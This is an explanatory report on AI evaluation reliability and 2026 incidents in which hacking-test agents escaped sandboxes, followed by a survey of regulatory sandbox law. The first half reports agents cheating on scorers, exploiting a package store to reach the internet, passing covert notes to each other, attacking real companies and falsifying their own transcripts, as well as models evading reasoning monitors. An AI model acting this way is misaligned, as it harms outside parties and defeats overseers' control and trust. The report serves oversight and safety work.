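One response is to make the test harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. Petri, an existing testing tool, used a language model to play the user and imitate the tools, but it often produced implausible results. The researchers studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to Anthropic's servers, and built a close copy of its tools and instructions.

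They then separated two sources of suspicion, the environment and the task. To isolate the environment, they summarised real coding jobs from AISI's own use of Claude Code and ran the same jobs through their simulation. When models had to pick which of two transcripts came from a test, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated assistant had an opportunity for sabotage, every model they compared still judged the transcripts more test-like than real use.

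Imitating real use more closely may not stop a model from suspecting a test if the task itself raises the suspicion, because few people yet give AI systems such sensitive work. Souly and colleagues offer a partial answer. A model given the same kind of task in real use will probably suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the test could still be representative. This answer depends on testers choosing tasks that the model will in fact receive. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but they add that a model might attempt it only when highly confident of not being caught, and their tests could miss such a model.

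An easier way to check whether test awareness affects results is to exclude the runs in which a model shows it. In OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. When tasks in which either model showed awareness were excluded, GPT-6 Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Awareness that appeared in the written reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement. The check can't exclude cases in which a model recognised a test but did not write that down.

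Researchers can examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find a pattern in these numbers that differs between the two. They can then strengthen or suppress the pattern while the model runs, which is called steering, and observe whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found such a pattern in an open model, Llama 3.3, and several other studies in which steering changed safety-related behaviour.

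*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extended this work with eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. The internal signal was still present after the researchers rewrote the prompts, so it did not come only from the test format. Steering could change the signal. The paper also argues that "evaluation awareness" covers several things, and a safety claim can mislead if it does not specify which one the tester measured. Suppressing one signal may leave others in place.

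These methods need access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models often lack. Steering also brings back an earlier problem, because the steered model is not the one the provider will release. If the steered model starts to misbehave, the tester has good reason to distrust the original result. If it still behaves well, the tester has to show that steering removed the model's recognition of the test and did not merely disrupt its work.

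### What a score counts

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

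The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for this measurement. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of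 others in software and research work.

The problem extends beyond METR's tasks. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Scores for good conduct have a similar weakness. In the sabotage study, Souly and colleagues used a language model to grade the transcripts, and it flagged some as attempted sabotage. People reviewed a sample of the flagged transcripts, and every one in the sample was a false alarm. Missed cases are harder to find, because nobody has a reason to read a transcript that the grader passed.

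OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks may have this problem. Its monitor judged misbehaviour partly from the model's written reasoning. The same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and that the model can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. The fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be partly due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's other tests also point to better behaviour and a monitor can still catch many destructive acts from the model's actions alone.

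### How many clean runs are enough

Even a perfect test can miss a rare failure. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

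Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an AI system completes n independent test runs without a failure, the "rule of three" puts the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. An AI system that controls a power network needs a far lower bound, because one wrong command can cut off thousands of homes.

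A test with too few runs can miss rare behaviour. In Apollo's work on GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would miss the behaviour about 60% of the time, and a tester would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When Apollo added an explanation of the harm that false labels would cause, the model falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.015%, or 150 failures in a million uses.

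The calculation treats every run as independent, but test runs often aren't. In the AISI study of hacking tasks described earlier, each model made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. If all 710 runs finished without a failure, the bound would be about 0.4%. But if failure depends mainly on the task, repeated attempts at the same task add little information. If it depends entirely on the task, only the 71 tasks count, and the bound rises to about 4%.

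If the grader detects only a fraction *d* of failures, the bound rises further, to 3/(*dn*). OpenAI's monitor raised no highest-severity flags for GPT-6 Astra in the 54,218 replayed tasks. That result is consistent with up to 55 failures of that severity per million tasks if the monitor caught every one, or 110 if it caught half.

A failure rate averaged over ordinary users would not show the risk from an attacker, who can keep trying until something works. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured how often hidden instructions in a document or web page could make an agent do something harmful. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases against GPT-6 Astra and in 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

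More runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but they don't help if the test is unrealistic or the model recognises that it is being tested. Repeated runs of long tasks are also expensive. Successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000. The model succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which was enough to show that it could break in, but by the reasoning above, that result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. Similarly, twelve safety-test runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 22%.

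## When AI systems reached beyond their test environments

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents in hacking tests had acted against real people or companies. The testers had turned off safeguards that the released models have, so the test environment was the main protection for outsiders. OpenAI's agents got past the isolation of their test environment. Anthropic's agents had an internet connection that staff did not know about. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

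| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended isolation** | No internet access and no contact between agents | No internet access | No access to AISI's other systems; internet allowed |
| **Way out** | Unknown flaws in a shared software service | A connection left open by mistake | A connection opened on purpose |
| **Who noticed first** | Hugging Face, the company under attack | Anthropic, in a review that followed OpenAI's disclosure | AISI's security team |
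| **Time from attack to public disclosure** | 10 days | About three months for the earliest case in the first disclosure; over seven months for a case found later | 10 days |

### Isolation that agents overcame

In early July, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym hacking benchmark on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Because they needed to install software during the test, OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a software package store that it hosted and that could download from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used the store to exchange messages and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

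The message board did not depend on those flaws. OpenAI's technical report explains that agents in training runs had started leaving each other notes in May, using a login that OpenAI had given to many sandboxes. Stronger barriers around each sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agents exchanged the notes through a service outside the sandboxes.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the July message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Some that found it refused to take part. The attackers ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke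 into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

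OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The package store crashed on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They blocked the flaws they knew of, but the leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

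Gold (2026), in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*, reported for CNN that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI's next alarm came on 19 July, when agents were attacking its own research systems. It connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July, eight weeks after agents first used the package store to get online.

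OpenAI stopped the evaluation, locked away the research model and removed the package store from the test environment. It moved the environment's workloads into microVMs and initially blocked all their outgoing network access. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) quotes a more drastic suggestion from Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said safer tests might require engineers to fly to a data centre and plug into its network instead of working through the cloud.

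### A connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic started the review and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By 24 July, it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

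In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. In a sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

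Anthropic notified Irregular and the three companies on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two companies it had reached by then had noticed anything. The earliest of these incidents dated from April.

The review also missed an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they overlooked the set of runs that included it. These runs had internet access, and staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case of similar or greater severity. The scale of the search is reassuring, but it also relied on automated review, which had already missed one incident.

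Such incidents are rare enough that an ordinary spot check would probably miss them. The six runs in the first disclosure were about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. The one-in-23,500 rate is not the chance that Claude will attack a real system once it is online, because the total also includes runs in which it could have obtained access but did not.

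In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude had written that the real systems were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, continued in most of the repeats, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

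Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's written reasoning. In a simulated task whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

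Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Anthropic has added a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

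- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The tester checks that the task has a solution.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows the run as it happens and ends it if the model goes outside its scope.

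Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," because an instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated ones.

### A connection opened on purpose

AISI's incident happened while it was comparing two simulated networks, in 122 runs across seven models. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code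 into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. That interval is probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The average also combines models with very different rates. The ten runs consisted of one of the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and nine of the 43 that used Mythos 5 (21%).

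AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, and AISI published its report on 4 August.

AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open internet access in hacking tests with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is adding detailed network controls and live monitoring to its hacking tests. For its later study of supply-chain attacks, AISI simulated the internet instead.

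### Impossible tasks and late alarms

Agents in all three organisations' tests had trouble completing the task in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that some tasks were impossible because the intended flaw could not be exploited. In some of AISI's runs, mistakes in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete without going out of scope. Anthropic's research model started looking for targets online when it could not reach the intended one.

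Checking that a task can be solved should therefore prevent some incidents but not all, because AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the information it needed. Testers also set some impossible tasks on purpose, and those tests need the strictest isolation.

Better monitoring might have limited the damage. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not use them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in its own incidents. However, a separate monitor that reads transcripts after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify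 the environment as simulated.

The transcript may also be wrong. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to change their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. Records of network traffic and logins are therefore a valuable second source if agents cannot reach them. They also produced the alerts that OpenAI and AISI did receive in June and July.

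OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Both developers also paused some training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. This pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026), and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Nolan reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic describes a narrower pause, covering its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, some of which were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. The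 pauses extended beyond hacking tests because training also gives agents tools and difficult tasks, and OpenAI's agents had first learned to use the message board during training.

### Who checks a test environment

Biologists who work with dangerous viruses must follow strict containment rules, but Gold reported in July that no comparable rules existed for AI agents. The outside investigations after the incidents all depended on agreement with the organisation being investigated.

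OpenAI invited METR to study the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

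OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, and Fortune (2026) reported that it asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but says that virtually all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes. METR therefore provides independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but not about why OpenAI let the June test continue or whether its new test environment is secure. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate its main findings.

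OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. It says this concern affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and covers transcripts from outside the incident period. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident, but had not settled the scope when it published its report. METR would then be the outside investigator for all three organisations, although METR's testing platform uses AISI's software. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught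 engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that Irregular is investigating its own part and has promised a white paper.

METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR also wants those researchers to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, The Decoder reports. It has documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents, including faked results and actions against users' wishes as well as escapes from tests.

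Members of the US Congress have also questioned whether developers can find these failures on their own. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic did find them through its own review, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The January case came to light because Anthropic was preparing material for an outside investigator.

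All these investigations began after the harm had occurred. An inspection before the test would probably have found the open connection in Irregular's environment, since trying to reach an outside website would have revealed it. An inspection would have been less useful at OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox beforehand without finding the flaws its agents later used.

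## What a regulatory sandbox changes in law

Unlike an isolated test environment, a regulatory sandbox can change the tester's legal duties, but only as far as the law lets the authority change them. This power often comes from an experimentation clause, a provision that gives an authority some case-by-case flexibility when someone tests a new product or approach. The Council of the EU encouraged wider consideration of such clauses in 2020, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Regulatory sandboxes and experimentation clauses as tools for better regulation*. An authority without this power, such as France's CNIL, can only give advice.

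Regulatory relief takes five broad forms, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Form of relief | What the participant may now do | What it owes people it harms | When the relief ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guidance only** | Nothing new, but it knows how the authority reads the rules | The same as any other company | There is no relief to end |
| **Promise not to enforce** | Break a specified rule without action by that authority | Compensation under ordinary law | When the agreement expires or the authority withdraws |
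| **Protection from fines** | Make certain mistakes without paying the usual fine | Compensation under ordinary law | When the trial ends or the participant breaks its conditions |
| **Waiver of a named rule** | Operate without following that rule | Compensation under the laws that still apply | When the testing period ends |
| **Temporary rule for the trial** | Follow the trial's own rules in place of the usual ones | Whatever the temporary rule and the law behind it provide | When the permission expires |

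These forms are ordered by how far each changes the law, which does not always match how much the company gains. A broad promise not to enforce can help a company more than a waiver of one minor rule. Real programmes also combine these forms.

### Guidance

Dubai's AI Sandbox, which the Dubai Future Foundation launched on 28 October 2026, offers participants technical and commercial expertise and tailored regulatory guidance, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency. The programme may also explore exemptions, "subject to approval by the relevant authorities", so joining does not guarantee one. Applications are open until 18 December 2026 to companies with at least a basic working product. Singapore has attracted companies without offering regulatory relief, by giving them grants and access to AI systems, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

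Utah has made guidance more formal. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, a company can sign a "joint interpretation agreement" with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency concerned. The agreement clarifies how a provision of state law applies to the company's AI system. The company must still obey the law, but the agency would find it hard to insist later on a stricter reading than the one it signed. The act does not require a court to accept that reading if an injured customer sues.

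### A promise not to enforce

Utah's other instrument is the regulatory mitigation agreement, which the act defines as permission to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede" that use. The relief can be weaker than the waiver this wording suggests. In agreements with three health companies, announced on 5 October 2026, Utah agreed only to forgo enforcement of specified rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, according to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight.

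Expect Fitness uses AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor conditions. August AI authorises refills of existing prescriptions for stable adults. Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical medicines for acne. Each of the three agreements covers the company and certain affiliated clinicians, and only for the service it describes. Federal law still applies in full, including the rules on controlled substances and medical devices.

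Utah's agreements do not shield anyone from liability or lower the professional standard of care, so an injured patient can still sue. Mondaq's *Utah Approves AI For Prescription Refill Process* describes them as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability". Whether the state waived a rule or only promised not to enforce it may matter in such a lawsuit. A waiver removes the rule for the participant, but a promise leaves it in place, and courts in many US states can treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. A company with only a promise could therefore face no penalty from the state and still lose a lawsuit partly because it broke the rule.

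### Protection from fines

Protection from fines covers less than a general promise not to enforce, since the authority can still order a company to change or stop what it is doing. It ranks higher here because it can be written into law, and the authority can't then withdraw it at will. The EU's AI Act, for example, protects sandbox participants from administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage.

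In Utah, the legal changes depend on each agreement, which can reduce civil fines during the trial or set a cure period, which is time to correct a breach before any penalty applies. ElizaChat, the developer of a mental wellness app for teenage students, signed such an agreement in December 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* reports that the company has 30 days to correct the problem if the app drifts into conversations that only a licensed therapist may hold. The company must also refer severe cases to trusted adults.

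A cure period is reasonable for mistakes a company can reverse, such as a missing website notice. It does less for a teenager who has already received bad advice, so the duty to involve an adult matters more here than the size of the fine.

### Waiver of a named rule

Texas relies on waivers in its sandbox, which the state's Department of Information Resources runs. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the code's *Definitions*, an approved participant can test an AI system on a limited basis without a state licence or registration. Testing can last up to 36 months, and the department can extend that period for good cause.

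The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Establishment of Sandbox Program* bars the attorney general from bringing charges, and state agencies from imposing a fine or suspending a licence, for a breach of a waived law during the testing period. The protection depends on when the breach happened, so the state cannot punish the company for it after testing ends, but later breaches are not protected.

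The part of Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, that contains its core prohibitions still applies to everyone, including sandbox participants. These include bans on intentionally encouraging self-harm and on unlawful discrimination. The attorney general must give a company notice and 60 days to correct a violation, according to National Law Review's *TRAIGA*. After that, penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected, and up to $200,000 for one it could not.

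Only the attorney general can enforce TRAIGA, so it gives little direct help to people harmed during a Texas sandbox test. The bar on state action does not cover private claims under other laws, such as negligence, but a claim that depended on the waived rule would probably be weaker.

A state can't waive federal law, and IAPP notes that participants may have to comply with laws outside the sandbox throughout a trial. As introduced by Senator Ted Cruz in September 2025, the SANDBOX Act would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal rules waived or modified for two years, with renewals up to a total of ten. Ten years would outlast several generations of most AI products, so an exemption that long is hard to describe as a trial.

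### A temporary rule for one trial

Vietnam's scheme comes closest to writing a separate set of rules for each trial. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026, and Decree 142/2026, which sets out the detailed procedure, followed on 1 May. A provincial People's Committee, a ministry or the Ministry of Public Security, depending on the case, issues a certificate to each participant. Viet Nam News reports what the certificate has to contain:

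- the scope, area, duration and scale of the test
- requirements on safety, security, data protection and risk management
- arrangements for reporting and monitoring, and the circumstances in which testing may be suspended or ended
- any exemption from ordinary legal requirements, or any reduction or adjustment of them.

Vietnam's relief can also be broader than Utah's or Texas's. The decree refers to the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation for exemptions from civil, criminal and administrative liability during a trial. An exemption from civil liability can affect what an injured person recovers, whereas Utah's health agreements leave injured people's claims intact. Participants in Vietnam still have some liability and must stay within the approved scope and follow the approved safety measures.

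The certificate gives no right to deploy the system after the trial. A company whose product depends on an exemption may therefore have to withdraw or redesign it. The United Arab Emirates has used a similar instrument since January 2019, when it set up a Regulations Lab that grants temporary licences for new technologies, including AI.

The UK government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025. Companies would run supervised trials in sectors such as healthcare and transport, under rules that the government or regulators had temporarily relaxed. Many obstacles in these sectors are in legislation, which a regulator such as the FCA can't waive, so the Growth Lab would probably need new legal powers to offer more than existing sandboxes do.

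### Ending a trial early

Relief normally ends on a fixed date, but a trial that is hurting people has to stop sooner. Utah's office can terminate an agreement at any time and for any reason. It must also audit participants regularly. A participant that breaks the law or its agreement can be removed immediately and face the full range of civil and criminal penalties.

The power to end a trial is useful only if the office learns about the harm. Utah Code's *Participation in Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory* originally required participants to report immediately any incident that led to consumer harm, a privacy breach or unauthorised use of data. Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) repealed that section from 6 May 2026. The statute no longer imposes a general duty to report immediately, but the office can still require reports through its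 rules or an individual agreement.

The same amendments removed restitution to users from the definition of regulatory mitigation, so protection for users now depends more on negotiation. They also allowed a second 12-month extension, which raises the maximum length of an agreement from two years to three.

On 4 December 2026, the Council of the EU adopted a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times reports that it calls on member states to have procedures for suspending or ending experiments that fail or could cause harm, so an authority that follows it does not have to wait until someone is injured. The recommendation also suggests that states set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover eligibility, the participant's liability, confidential information and an exit strategy for bringing the product to market. In cross-border trials, the states involved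 would agree in advance how to divide responsibility between their authorities.

The recommendation allows for temporary exemptions in sandboxes but leaves the choice to each state. It is meant for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to the Commission's press release of 9 September, reproduced in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU)* (2026). The AI Act's own sandbox scheme therefore continues separately. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, grants that the Commission's proposal looked like modest, non-binding coordination, but considers it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That may prove right if states use their trials to revise rules. Because the recommendation is non-binding, however, it does not settle who must compensate someone injured in a trial.

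### Who gains and who carries the risk

Supporters of regulatory relief argue that some rules block useful systems, and that regulators can only learn whether such a rule is needed by relaxing it under supervision. According to IAPP, the regulator should end a trial with data on the product's benefits and on whether the relaxed rule was necessary and effective. Some regulators have changed rules after earlier sandboxes because the rules hampered innovation without helping consumers.

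Utah and Texas have both created ways for trials to inform legislation. Utah's office reports its findings to a legislative committee every year and can recommend new laws. Under the Texas Statutes, the state's AI council receives reports on the sandbox, but its listed task is to recommend improvements to the programme.

Critics object that regulatory relief moves risk onto people who did not choose it. Utah's Medical Licensing Board raised a related concern about the state's first pilot for prescription refills, run by the company Doctronic. The board warned that AI would authorise refills without adequate clinical oversight. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division declined to suspend the pilot.

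How well each argument holds up depends on the rule in question. A state might, for example, require clinics to register only the name and supplier of each AI tool they use. Waiving this duty would save clinics some time and barely affect patients, so the critics' objection has little force. The supporters' point about evidence is also weak, because the state can, without waiving the duty, ask clinics how long registration takes and check whether anyone consults the register. If the register is useless, the state should abolish it for every clinic, since a waiver would help only those in the programme.

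Some duties that look like paperwork serve a substantive purpose. Applying for a licence involves forms, but the licence may also depend on a check of the applicant's competence. Utah's repealed reporting duty required companies to send an office information that could have led it to stop a harmful trial. An authority should therefore find out who uses a document, and how, before treating the duty to supply it as a formality.

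A physician's approval of each prescription is clearly a safety duty, and Nolla Health's acne pilot relaxes it in stages. The app scores the severity of a patient's acne from photographs of the face taken at five angles, then selects a medicine from a restricted list. Holland & Knight sets out the stages:

1. Two physicians review every prescription before it goes to the pharmacist.
2. The app sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacist, and physicians review all of them afterwards.
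3. Physicians review only a sample, which must include at least 10% of cases.

The app can advance only if its prescriptions match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time. It also must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not receive the drug or who needs a physician immediately.

The first stage weakens the supporters' case for going straight to a waiver, because the state can measure how often the app and the physicians disagree while prior review still protects every patient. To learn how patients fare when nobody corrects the app in time, the state must relax the rule. The critics' objection then becomes serious, because a physician may discover a mistake only after the patient has started using the medicine. In the last stage, up to nine in ten prescriptions may get no physician review.

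The thresholds for moving between stages also allow more risk than they might seem to. A 95% match means the physicians may disagree with one prescription in twenty. The strength of a perfect record on hard stops as evidence depends on how many such patients the app has seen. If it had correctly stopped 100 out of 100, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

The risk may be acceptable for a topical acne medicine. Refills can be riskier, since missing a drug interaction or a worsening illness could do lasting damage. August AI's agreement limits this danger by excluding controlled drugs, new prescriptions and dose changes, and the system screens patients for interactions and suicidality.

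Patients choose to use these services, which partly answers the critics. But a patient can agree to use an app without knowing that the state has stopped enforcing a rule that would otherwise apply. Utah's agreements must specify any disclosures required for consumers, so the value of a patient's consent depends on how clearly those disclosures explain the relief. Consent is harder to rely on with an app such as ElizaChat's, which schools can offer to their students.

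Compensating people who are harmed is the other option, but Utah only partly provides for it. An applicant must show that it has enough money to meet its obligations during the test, but the state accepts no responsibility for losses. The standard for entry is also fairly low, since on benefits and risks the applicant has to show only "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". An injured patient who sues may still have to prove that the company or its clinicians fell below the professional standard of care, and the company may have run out of money.

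Waiving a safety duty is easier to defend when any harm would be reversible and the safeguard stays in place until the system has handled enough difficult cases. It is also easier to defend if someone other than the body that granted the waiver can suspend the trial. In Utah, the medical board could object to the refill pilot, but the officials responsible for the pilot still decided whether it would continue.

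## The EU's AI regulatory sandbox, from application to exit report

The AI Act requires every EU member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. Articles 57 to 59 govern the sandboxes, and Article 60 governs real-world testing outside them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline for opening a sandbox from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

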